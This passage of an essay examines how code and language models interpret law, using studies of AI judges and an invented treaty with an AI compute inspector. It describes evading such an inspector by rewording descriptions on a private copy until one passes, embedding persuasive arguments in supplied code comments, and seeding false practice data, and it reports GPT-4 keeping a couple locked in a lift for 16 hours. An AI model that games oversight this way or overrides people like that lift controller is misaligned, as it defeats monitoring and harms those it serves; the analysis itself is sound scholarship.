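A programmer can also change a rule by leaving something out. In 2005 Florida accepted applications for public assistance only online, and the form made applicants choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Caseworkers could not override the form. Nobody had adopted a rule excluding these relatives, but they could not apply until a lawsuit led the state to agree to fix the form.

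The Colorado and Florida cases show that code can displace law for long periods. They are weaker evidence about interpretation, because most of the wrong rules were not plausible readings of the law. No reasonable reading of federal law denied Medicaid to those pregnant women, so the programmers were like Hart's scorer disallowing an obvious goal. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a working paper by Citron and Ryan Calo, attributes such errors more often to mistake or inattention.

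Citron took many of her Colorado examples from notes that recorded corrections to the code. Those notes would not include a programmer's choice between two reasonable readings, because there would be no error to correct. Her evidence therefore probably leaves out the choices that come closest to lawmaking. It may also leave out mistakes in people's favor, because people who received too much had little reason to complain and sue as those who lost benefits did. The objection to overpaid food stamps came from the federal government, which eventually pursued Colorado for more than $10 million.

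Citron's argument also bears on whether courts should accept an agency's reading of a rule once it is in software. Calo and Citron (2021) argue that when agencies automate, they can abandon the expertise that justifies their existence. Chevron deference rested partly on agencies' expertise and political accountability, and a programmer who guesses at the meaning of a benefits rule has neither. An unexplained line of code also gives a judge no reasoning to weigh under Skidmore.

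### The case for Rules as Code

Supporters of Rules as Code, a movement to publish law in a form computers can run, could reply that Colorado started too late. Its programmers received finished laws and could not ask the legislature what it meant. In a 2020 report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, James Mohun and Alex Roberts proposed that governments produce an official coded version of their rules alongside the text. If drafters and programmers work on both versions together, they can find ambiguities while the lawmaker can still settle them.

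Suppose a programmer is coding the sea bass bill while it is still a draft, and she has to define length. She asks the drafter whether to measure to the tip of the tail or the fork, the drafter asks the minister, and the legislature votes on a bill that contains the answer. Test cases can reveal gaps too. If somebody had tested the EU's draft air travel regulation on a flight like the Sturgeon family's, legislators would have seen that it gave no compensation for long delays, and they could have settled the question before the Court of Justice did.

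Co-drafting is a good answer to Citron where nobody intended the ambiguity, because it moves the choice of reading from a programmer to a public process before anybody has relied on one. It also makes a better case for Rules as Code than some supporters' claim that precise rules can be coded on a plain reading. The speed limit and the rule that each debt stands alone were both precise, but a plain reading wasn't enough to code either.

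The answer is weaker for words that lawmakers left vague on purpose. "Undue hardship" lets a judge consider misfortunes Congress did not foresee. If legislators have to replace it with a number, they may choose a crude one or fail to agree. Programmers can avoid this problem by coding only the structure of the rule and leaving the vague term to a person. One of the mixed teams did roughly this when its tool sent student debtors to a lawyer.

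Programmers may also influence the content of the law. Citron cites a Massachusetts legal services worker who said that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be hard and expensive to automate. If programmers help draft statutes, they may push for provisions that are easier to automate there too. The change would at least be visible in the text, but legislators could reject it only if somebody told them why the easier version was there. The bankruptcy experiment does not show how well co-drafting works, because none of its teams could consult the people who wrote the law.

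### Text or code?

Co-drafting produces two versions of a rule, one in text and one in code, and they will eventually conflict. If the text prevails, the code is one reading of it, which a court can reject. If the code prevails, the rule is whatever the program does, just as the score is whatever the scorer says in Hart's game of "scorer's discretion". A driver with 500 tickets could not then argue that the program had miscounted.

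Software that applies a law can be written so that people can still check it against the legal text. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes M++, a language that computer scientists designed to express provisions of the French tax code. They can prove mathematically that M++ programs are correct, and the programs follow the structure of the tax laws they formalise. Such a proof checks a program against a specification, so it cannot show that the specification reflects a correct interpretation of the tax code. The matching structure helps with that, because a lawyer who disputes an interpretation can look for the part of the program that applies it.

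Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who led the European computational law research project COHUBICOL, is more sceptical. In a 2020 essay she warned that code-driven law risks "freezing the future". When an unforeseen case arises under a written law, a lawyer can propose a new reading and a judge can accept it. Code already contains an answer, even if its programmer never imagined the case. Escher and colleagues cite her view that computers are suited only to applying rules whose ambiguity somebody has already removed. If she is right, whoever removes the ambiguity holds the interpretive authority in practice.

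Her objection is less serious where people can easily reach a judge or official who will read the text for themselves. A motorist can contest a ticket in court, but the relatives in Florida could not even submit an application. Giving the text legal priority over the software does not solve this problem by itself. Colorado's statutes always outranked its software, yet cancer patients still waited almost two years after the newspaper report for a correction.

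The Colorado rules were at least in tables that officials could inspect and correct. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho reports that one state agency has since said its AI system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. If that is true, no programmer chose the interpretations the system applies, and there may be no table that lists them.

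## What changes when a language model does the interpreting?

Code written to enforce the invented 10^26 clause would either add fine-tuning to the total or leave it out, and an expert could check which. A language model that reads the treaty again at each inspection contains no written rule for this. Whether it counts fine-tuning depends on how people used "training run" in the text it learned from, the later training that shaped its behaviour, and the prompt and anything else it reads in the same session.

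If a language model's operators freeze its weights and always take the most probable answer, the same input should produce the same verdict. But to learn how the model reads a clause, people have to give it many cases and infer the reading from its answers.

Asking the model for its reasons helps less than one might hope. The law professor Eric Posner warned in an April 2026 lecture that it is "not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for an AI system's decisions, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

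### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 shut the doors and still had them shut 16 hours later, when one passenger was crying. It had treated infection as a worse harm than imprisonment, a ranking that the law's wording neither requires nor rules out.

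The researchers then measured how often models disagree about what a rule requires. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide the training of its Claude models, and reworded them as commands, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They had five freely available models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 2-27B and Gemma 3-27B) judge 5,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. Each model answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule.

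The measure of disagreement was Shannon entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges that gave verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. If they split four to one, it is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72. A three-to-two split gives about 0.97, and an even split, which five judges cannot produce, would give 1. Entropy does not measure accuracy, because it is also 0 when all five judges make the same mistake.

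For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The judges disagreed in 94% of conversations on the most divisive rule, which required a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, compared with 24% on a rule about opposing torture and slavery. Much of the disagreement about equality was probably over relevance. Most conversations don't involve equality, so a judge must decide whether a reply that never mentions it has broken the rule.

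He and colleagues also told the models to read each rule narrowly, by its plain words, or broadly, by its purpose, and selected the conversations where these instructions produced opposite verdicts. Without either instruction, all five models favored the broad reading on average, though to different degrees, and most favored the narrow reading on a few rules. If parties don't specify a method in the prompt, the model will therefore still apply one that they didn't choose.

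### Prescribing a method

Lawyers have long tried to control interpreters by prescribing how they should read. The researchers adapted twelve methods from *Reading Law*, a manual by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, and tried each on the five rules that divided the judges most. The table gives the average entropy over all 5,000 conversations.

| What the rule requires of a reply | No method | Best method | Which method did best |
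|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat anything unlisted as excluded |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word some effect |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat anything unlisted as excluded |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the purpose, or make the parts compatible |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Make the parts compatible |

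The best method for each rule cut disagreement by between a quarter and a third. Much disagreement remained, averaging 0.40, which is what the panel would produce if it split four to one in 55% of conversations and agreed in the rest. These figures also overstate the technique's benefit, because nobody could know beforehand which method would suit which rule. Reading for purpose worked well for the rule on assumptions about the user but slightly increased disagreement on the rule about human control. The best single method for all five rules, giving every word some effect, lowered average disagreement from 0.67 to 0.52.

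Article 31 of the Vienna Convention already prescribes a method for interpreting treaties, and the parties to a treaty could paste it into the prompt. On this evidence, doing so would bring different models' interpretations somewhat closer together but would not make them agree.

### Rewriting the rule

Rewriting the rules appeared to work much better. In this test, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, simulated twelve interpreters by judging each conversation once under each of twelve methods. The researchers again chose the five rules with the most disagreement, this time among the simulated interpreters, and a smaller model proposed new wordings. In the more successful version, they trained the smaller model by rewarding wordings that produced agreement and stayed close to the original text.

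| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
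| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72% to 95% among twelve versions of one model, but the researchers did not try the new wordings on the panel of five models. Results for the equality rule suggest that the reduction might not carry over. The five models disagreed about this rule more than any other, yet it was among the most stable when Qwen2.5 applied it under different methods, so a drafter who tested it on Qwen2.5 alone would have thought it clear.

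Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial change of meaning in any of the five rewrites in the table. A lawyer might find one in the first three, which all turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something, and a negotiator would treat that change as a concession. For example, a neutral account of the Roman slave trade arguably breaks a duty to oppose slavery, but it complies with a duty not to promote it. The change probably explains much of the new agreement, because a reply on an unrelated subject now plainly complies.

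A less successful version of the technique, which prompted the smaller model instead of training it, rewrote the rule on long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme, but the seven reviewers rejected this wording. In their paper, He and colleagues conclude that people must review rewritten rules, since agreement among interpreters does not guarantee that a rule still does what its makers wanted.

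These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and principles about humanity's benefit are vaguer than a limit on operations. People also did not judge the same conversations, so the study cannot show that models disagree more than human inspectors would.

Larger models interpreting a more detailed text also disagreed. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether replies were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous under OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the document's principles and wording.

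### A rule among other rules

In November 2026 some of the same researchers published a test of newer models, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B and Olmo-3-32B to judge replies against a single rule from the Model Spec, and then against that rule as part of a set of up to 57.

In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin, a sleep aid, was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when shown only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when shown all 57 rules. When the added rules changed a verdict, they almost always made it more lenient, and every model tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew. Liao and colleagues report that the affected rules included some of the Model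 Spec's most important, such as one that requires a model to stay within the scope of autonomy agreed with its user.

Some leniency may be justified, because one rule can properly qualify another. In the melatonin case, though, the model's reasoning included no competing rule, only a possible "minor concern" about a missing disclaimer. If treaties produce the same effect, two governments that add a clause on incident reports could make their inspector less likely to report a breach of the 10^26 limit, without changing the limit's wording. They could have the model check each clause separately, but Article 31 requires interpreters to read terms in context.

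Asking the models to reason in a structured way did not reliably make them consistent, but further training of the judge and clearer rules both improved consistency.

### Rewording the question

In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", in an insurance case over an in-ground trampoline. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers depend on how the judge phrases the question. They phrased each of 138 insurance disputes as a question in nine different ways and put the questions to 15 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo. One dispute was over whether a satellite navigation unit counts as a car "accessory".

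A model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. That number overstates the problem because some wordings were contorted, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that a person was not covered, which confuses people too. But even without the four wordings that most often changed the verdict, a model gave the same verdict under the remaining five only a third of the time. GPT-4 was more consistent than most, giving the same verdict under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes.

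More than 1,300 people had judged the same disputes in an earlier study. With a cut-off chosen to best fit the human answers, GPT-4's answers to the plain yes-or-no question matched the majority's view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked and the paint ruined her walls. Her policy covered a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's answers strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

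GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other models had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions, so these numbers are weak evidence of how much rewording would change a current model's verdicts. The work by Liao and colleagues is better evidence that surrounding text still affects verdicts in 2026.

The inspected party may supply some of the text that an AI inspector reads. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal argument could sway every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. A state could include an argument for its own interpretation in the documents it supplies, perhaps in the comments that programmers leave beside their code.

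### Machines against judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran took an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges and repeated it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect. GPT-4o instead followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

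They call GPT-4o a "formalist judge", one that applies legal rules without regard to the merits of the people involved. Two governments might prefer that in an inspector, since neither would want sympathy for the other side's engineers to influence it. In a second experiment, which Posner described in his lecture, AI models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models made no mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

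Formalism is less useful when a rule requires judgement. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide justly disregarded the law. A single phrase in the prompt could determine whether an AI inspector excused a laboratory that accidentally exceeded a limit.

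Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models from six companies to put numbers on what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also surveyed 500 people, asking half for the reasonable amount and half for the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and companies, and were closest to the views of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues consider these patterns suggestive and want more systematic research.

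### A new version of the same inspector

Suppose an AI inspector reports whichever verdict it gives the higher probability. A company fine-tunes last year's model, and the total passes 10^26 operations only if both years' work counts. The inspector's current version gives "breach" a probability of 55%. Its operators then install a new version that reads unfamiliar file formats better, and that version gives "breach" 45%. The treaty, the prompt and the company's records have not changed, but the inspector stops reporting a breach. The update has exempted fine-tuning, although nobody chose to do so and the engineers who installed it may not know.

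Developers change how their models handle law for reasons unrelated to any change in the law. Escher's *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) covered 23 models released since 2023. Developers had trained early chatbots to avoid giving legal advice, then reconfigured popular later ones to refuse less and help more. The audit concerns whether models answer legal questions, not whether their reading of a given rule has changed. He and colleagues included two generations each of Qwen and Gemma in their panel, but did not report how many verdicts changed between generations.

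Switching to another company's model can change answers drastically. In Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether a business should break a contract when it has a better offer and can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time, although every model correctly calculated the price at which a breach would be profitable. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 more willing to advise a breach and Gemini 2.5 Pro less willing. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells AI tools to lawyers, and giving business advice is not the same as interpreting a clause. Still, the models gave nearly opposite advice on identical facts, which shows how much a buyer's choice of supplier can affect the answer.

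*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are unreliable authorities on what words mean because private interests inherently shape them. In a treaty between two rival countries, the company that trains the AI inspector would probably also be based in one of them or in an ally of one.

### One reading for every site

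Human inspectors sometimes interpret a clause differently, and their disagreement can reveal that it is unclear. Suppose ten inspectors visit 50 sites where the work is legal only if the clause doesn't cover fine-tuning. If three of the ten think it doesn't, about 15 sites pass and 35 receive a breach report. The companies compare results and complain, and the governments learn that their clause is ambiguous. A single model that always read the clause the same way would pass all 50 sites or report all 50. If it passed them all, there would be no conflicting verdicts to alert anyone to the problem.

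The model's reading would therefore be as general as a regulation, and harder to notice than the conflicting rulings of American appeals courts. Consistency removes one of the ordinary ways people discover that a rule has two meanings. It still has value, and Katz and Zamir consider it generally a virtue in decision-making, though they also discuss its shortcomings.

Adding different models restores some variety, though perhaps less than adding the same number of independent people would. Patel and colleagues note that companies train their models on overlapping collections of web text and by similar methods, which may lead the models to similar answers. A panel of models could therefore agree unanimously because the clause's meaning is plain, or because they all learned the same habit from the same websites.

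### Testing the interpreter before hiring it

Models are easier to test than human interpreters. The war crimes experiment used 31 judges, and a judge who had decided one version of the case could hardly approach another with a fresh mind. A model can judge each version without seeing the others. To compare methods on just five rules, He and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million verdicts from models. Before adopting an inspector, two governments could write thousands of boundary cases, changing one fact at a time, to find the point at which fine-tuning turns a lawful project into a breach. If they disliked the answer, they could rewrite the clause while both could still refuse to sign.

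Disagreement among models can also show drafters where their text is weak. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two worthwhile values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. All five of OpenAI's models failed a check against the Model Spec in 9.7% of the scenarios where their responses differed widely, compared with 0.7% of those where they responded alike. When the researchers examined cases where all five had failed, they found principles that contradicted each other or had more than one reasonable meaning.

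*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) disagrees with supporters of using models in court, who it says consider them already "good enough" for judges to seriously consider trusting their help with interpretation. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin 2026) proposes that the judiciary run its own secure facility for testing the most advanced models. Treaty parties could do the same, and would learn more about a frozen model than anyone knows about a newly appointed human inspector.

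Their findings would apply only to the version, prompt and surrounding text they tested. As the melatonin case suggests, testing the 10^26 clause alone might not predict the model's verdict when it reads the whole treaty. Each state could also privately try hundreds of descriptions of a forbidden project on its copy of the inspector until one passed. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a user rewords a question until the model gives the desired answer. A state cannot do this with a human inspector, who would notice the repeated questions.

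## Does an AI inspector's encoding amend the agreement it enforces?

A state that privately tests descriptions of a project on its copy of the inspector is looking for the point at which the inspector stops reporting. The invented agreement forbids any training run of more than 10^26 operations, so that point depends on which operations the encoding adds together.

Suppose Developer One works in one of the two countries and Developer Two in the other. Developer One uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model, 5 × 10^25 to train the same model further a year later, and 2 × 10^25 to generate training data for it. Developer Two uses 7 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations for the same jobs. The table gives the figure the inspector compares with the limit, in units of 10^25 operations, so anything above 10 is a breach.

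| What the encoding counts | Developer One | Developer Two | Reports issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each job alone | 7, no report | 7, no report | 0 |
| All training of one model | 12, breach | 9, no report | 1 |
| All training plus data generation | 14, breach | 11, breach | 2 |

The clause and the developers' conduct are the same in every row, and a competent lawyer could defend each way of counting. Real laws contain something like all three. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California, which also uses a figure of 10^26, counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes together with the original training run. The EU also includes synthetic data generation when it decides whether a model poses "systemic risk". But when a second company modifies the model, the EU counts only the modification. According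 to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that did Developer One's further training would exceed that threshold, but one that did Developer Two's would not. These laws use computing power to decide which companies have duties, though, and do not ban training runs.

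Smaller choices can change a verdict too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations used to generate all 100. If Developer Two used only a tenth of its generated data, and the inspector counted only that tenth, its total would fall from 11 to 9.2. The guidelines also exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, so an encoding copied from them would let Developer Two lower its total to 9 by publishing its data.

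The guidelines define "training compute" in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, it means computing that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, it means nearly all the computing that adds to the model's capabilities. Companies may estimate the total if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a developer could estimate 8.5 when the true total is 11, or 9.3 when it is 12. An honest but low estimate could keep either developer under the invented limit, except where Developer One's total is 14.

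### Why uncorrected errors should tend towards laxity

Suppose both governments would have said, if asked, that the limit covers all training of one model. An encoding that also counts data generation is too strict. The inspector reports Developer Two at 11, that developer's government protests, and the two governments compare what they thought they had agreed. An encoding that counts each job separately is too lax. The inspector passes Developer One at 12, and the other government hears nothing. So if an inspector reports only violations, its reports alert governments when the encoding is too strict but not when it is too lax.

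This imbalance matters more as engineers keep updating the encoding. Suppose each update is as likely to make it stricter as laxer, and by about the same amount. Let *s* and *l* be the chances that the parties notice and reverse a strict change and a lax one, respectively. A lax change then survives with probability 1 − *l* and a strict one with probability 1 − *s*, so each update adds, on average, (*s* − *l*)/2 more surviving lax changes than strict ones. If the parties catch 80% of strict changes and 10% of lax ones, 20 updates will leave an average of seven more lax changes than strict ones, although nobody intended to weaken the agreement.

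These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how real inspectors drift. The formula also assumes that updates start out evenly balanced, which may be wrong. In the bankruptcy experiment, law students made a vague rule harsher when they encoded it, whereas adding rules to a language model's prompt almost always made its verdicts more lenient. An inspector built on a language model might therefore become lenient faster than the formula predicts.

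A report also does not guarantee that the parties will correct an error that makes the rule too strict. Developer Two's government has to persuade the other side that its protest is not an excuse for cheating, and a weak state might give in.

The inspected side is most likely to notice an error that makes the inspection too lax. Developer One knows that it used 12 and that no report followed, but has little reason to tell anyone. The other government may be keeping a similar secret about one of its own developers. Each side could then believe that it alone had found a gap in the inspection, while both were subject to a weaker limit than the one they thought they had signed.

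### Developers who keep clear of the limit

The argument so far assumes that developers work close to the limit, but a developer that fears a report may stay well below it. Suppose Developer Two thinks there is a one-half chance that the inspector counts data generation. If the full project is worth *G* to it and a report would cause it a loss of *L*, it should go ahead only if *G* is greater than *L*/2. A report could bring sanctions or a diplomatic crisis, so the loss may easily be ten times the gain.

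Developer Two would then do better to cut its pre-training from 7 to 5.9. Its totals under the three encodings become 5.9, 7.9 and 9.9, and the inspector issues no report for any of them. A strict encoding is now as hard to notice as a lax one, even though it restrains Developer Two more than either government intended. In the formula, *s* falls towards *l*, and the drift towards laxity slows or stops.

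In the EU, the European Commission invites providers to contact its AI Office, so a company in doubt about the rules can ask. The regulator also learns from these questions where its rules are unclear. But a developer of a secret military model could hardly ask a rival state whether the model's training data counts.

However, it could find out exactly where the limit lay by trying the question on a private copy of the inspector. Its government could then complain about a reading that was too strict without waiting for a report, but would have no reason to mention one that was too lax. The tendency towards laxity would therefore return.

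Self-policing is therefore a good objection only where developers fear a report, are unsure of the encoding, and cannot test it. It also makes the agreement restrain whichever country is more worried about breaking it. If the encoding counts each job alone, a bold developer can use 14 while a cautious one keeps its total to 9.9, and neither government receives a report.

### What the governments knew and accepted

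Whether the encoding has legally amended the treaty depends on what the governments knew and accepted, and the answer differs across four situations.

Suppose first that the parties knowingly approve the encoding by signing an annex under which the inspector adds up all training of one model and leaves out data generation. If they sign it with the treaty, it is part of the context in which Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to read the clause. The same article lets parties give a term a special meaning. If they sign the annex later, it is a subsequent agreement about how to apply the treaty. The International Law Commission (2018) observes in its commentary that states and courts generally give parties wide scope to interpret a treaty by later agreement, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of its words. In either case, Developer One is in breach at 12 and Developer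 Two is not in breach at 9, because the parties chose a reading with this result.

The approval has to cover the interpretation itself, however. A minister can understand a one-page rule about what to add up, but not the file of numbers that makes up a language model. If the two governments first tried the model on a thousand boundary cases and accepted its answers, it is fair to treat them as having agreed on those cases, and perhaps on very similar ones. It would be hard to argue that they had also agreed to its answers about a kind of training nobody had tested.

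In many negotiations the governments would probably approve only the text and leave the encoding to technical staff. The treaty might authorize a joint committee to define its terms, and the committee's definition would then have whatever force the treaty provides. Without such a delegation, the parties have not agreed to the programmers' choice. If a good-faith reading of "training run" covers all training of one model, Developer One has broken the treaty at 12 even though the inspector passed it.

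Friendly exchanges between the two technical teams also do not easily amount to an agreement between their governments. The International Law Commission cites an arbitration over Germany's external debts, in which one side argued that letters between the agencies administering the debt showed a tacit understanding. The tribunal rejected this argument because one of those agencies, the Bank of England, had taken a different view. A single dissenting memo from an engineer's office might likewise defeat a claim that the governments had tacitly agreed to an encoding.

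### Ten years without a report

The case is harder if both governments rely on the inspector for years without questioning it. Suppose it has counted each job separately for a decade, and then one government discovers Developer One's total of 12 and alleges a breach. Developer One's government replies that ten years of shared practice have settled what the clause means.

The best argument for counting an AI inspector's encoding as practice that bears on the agreement's interpretation is its consistency. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body once described such practice as a "concordant, common and consistent" series of acts, and software that applies the same rule every day fits that description better than any human inspectorate could. But the International Law Commission declined to make this formula the test. In its view, even a single act can count if it establishes the parties'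 agreement, and how much a practice counts may depend on whether it is more than "technical or unmindful repetition". Thousands of automatic checks may be only that kind of repetition.

Silence is an even weaker basis, because it counts as acquiescence only where the circumstances called for a reaction. Siam had at least received the map that put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. A government that never saw the encoding or received a report had nothing to react to, so its silence shows only that it believed nothing was wrong, not that it accepted a lax reading.

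The answer is less clear if the government could have looked and did not. Suppose both governments hold the source code, and one line tells the program to take the largest job instead of the sum. A programmer would see what that line does within minutes, so a tribunal could reasonably treat a government as knowing it, as the judges did with Siam and the map. If the same rule is in a language model's weights, the government could have discovered it only by testing the model on the right case, and it would be harsh to hold the government to the rule if it had no reason to test that case.

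Both governments may have known this from their own developers' experience, but that would not be enough either, because they would not share an understanding if each kept its knowledge secret from the other.

Cases in which practice has arguably amended a treaty are very different. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly permitted the death penalty. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom*, as the International Law Commission recounts, the European Court of Human Rights found strong indications that the member states had since amended the Convention to ban it. All but two had signed a protocol against it, all but three of the signatories had ratified, and states had consistently observed a moratorium on executions. The governments acted openly and knew they were giving up the right to use the death penalty.

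Developer One's government has a stronger argument about past training. It appointed the inspector jointly with the other government and planned its research around ten years without a report, so it might fairly ask not to be penalised for a flaw that both governments overlooked. A tribunal could accept that argument and impose no penalty for the old training, while still holding that the limit covers all training of a single model from now on.

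### After an update

In the last situation, the governments knowingly approved an inspector that adds up all training of one model, but a new version judges each job alone. Developer One, which the old version would have reported at 12, now passes. The parties' agreed reading has not changed, so in law the new version is misapplying the treaty. If the new version instead adds data generation to the total, it reports Developer Two at 11 for conduct that the old version accepted, and the governments will probably hear about the change within days.

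The parties might have agreed in advance to accept updates, but how much that consent covers would itself need interpreting. Permission to keep the software secure and up to date would not naturally include permission to change what it counts. The parties could grant a wider permission, and the EU has something like it. The European Commission says that its list of computing that companies need not count may change as technology evolves, and that it may amend or withdraw its guidelines. It can do so without altering the AI Act, but companies can read the new guidelines and object.

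A state could also argue that "training run" is a generic term whose meaning the parties expected to evolve, as the International Court of Justice held of "commerce" in the San Juan River case. The old and new versions might then each have been correct when they were in use. This argument has some force if engineers everywhere have changed how they use the term, but an update does not show that they have.

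### Agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* explores a related idea, in which states would build AI agents for economic, military or intelligence work that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. The article suggests that this might let governments make credible promises with less intrusive inspection, since an agent that refuses unlawful orders is harder to misuse.

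In the simplest design it describes, an agent given a new task first looks for treaty provisions that the task might breach. It reasons through the plausible readings of each provision and, if the text is unclear, may turn to other international law or to the rulings of a body attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely a breach is and refuses the task if the risk is higher than the states have decided to accept.

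That accepted risk strongly affects how the agreement is interpreted. An agent planning Developer One's further training might see a 40% chance that last year's training counts towards the limit. Under the same clause, it would go ahead if the states had accepted any risk below 50% and refuse if they had accepted only 10%.

The article does not regard the agent as a lawmaker. It treats the treaty text as a technical constraint on the agent, which has no legal duties of its own. The Vienna Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so an agent may apply its rules, but the resulting readings are an "internal compliance mechanism" that guides the agent's own conduct and binds nobody else.

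*Treaty-Following AI* argues that states should answer for their AI agents, and that legally treating the agents' conduct as the state's own (attribution) would need only a modest development of existing law. An agent depends completely on its state's computing and acts under the state's control, and the state can also adopt the agent's conduct as its own. The main obstacle is an official commentary under which an act of a state must involve some human act or omission. The article replies that people still deploy and instruct the agents, which may be enough human involvement.

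If an agent's acts belong to its state, they might also become evidence of state practice. The article predicts that one agent will make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, and suggests that such a record could anchor a treaty's meaning. It warns that states could plant false evidence of legal practice, and cites as a model a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what chatbots learn. It also suggests that a treaty might direct agents to follow mainly one another's practice, so that their readings converge. It acknowledges that treating agents' readings as a state's own view of the law would be contentious.

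Elsewhere the article advises human lawyers to limit their use of AI in interpreting international law, partly to avoid self-reinforcing loops. That warning also applies to its suggestion about convergence. If the first agents happened to count each job separately, later ones would find thousands of precedents for doing so, none from a government that had thought about the question. *Large Language Models and International Law* anticipates that lawyers will use language models to learn how states have applied the law. A model could then report a reading produced by other models as settled practice.

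### What carries over to inspectors

The article's central legal point also applies to AI inspectors. However often a machine applies a treaty, it does not become an authority on it, because only the parties, or someone they have empowered, can give an interpretation that binds them. The danger of feedback loops also applies, particularly if engineers train each new inspector on its predecessor's verdicts, as does the article's unanswered question of how to hold successive versions of a model to the same obligations.

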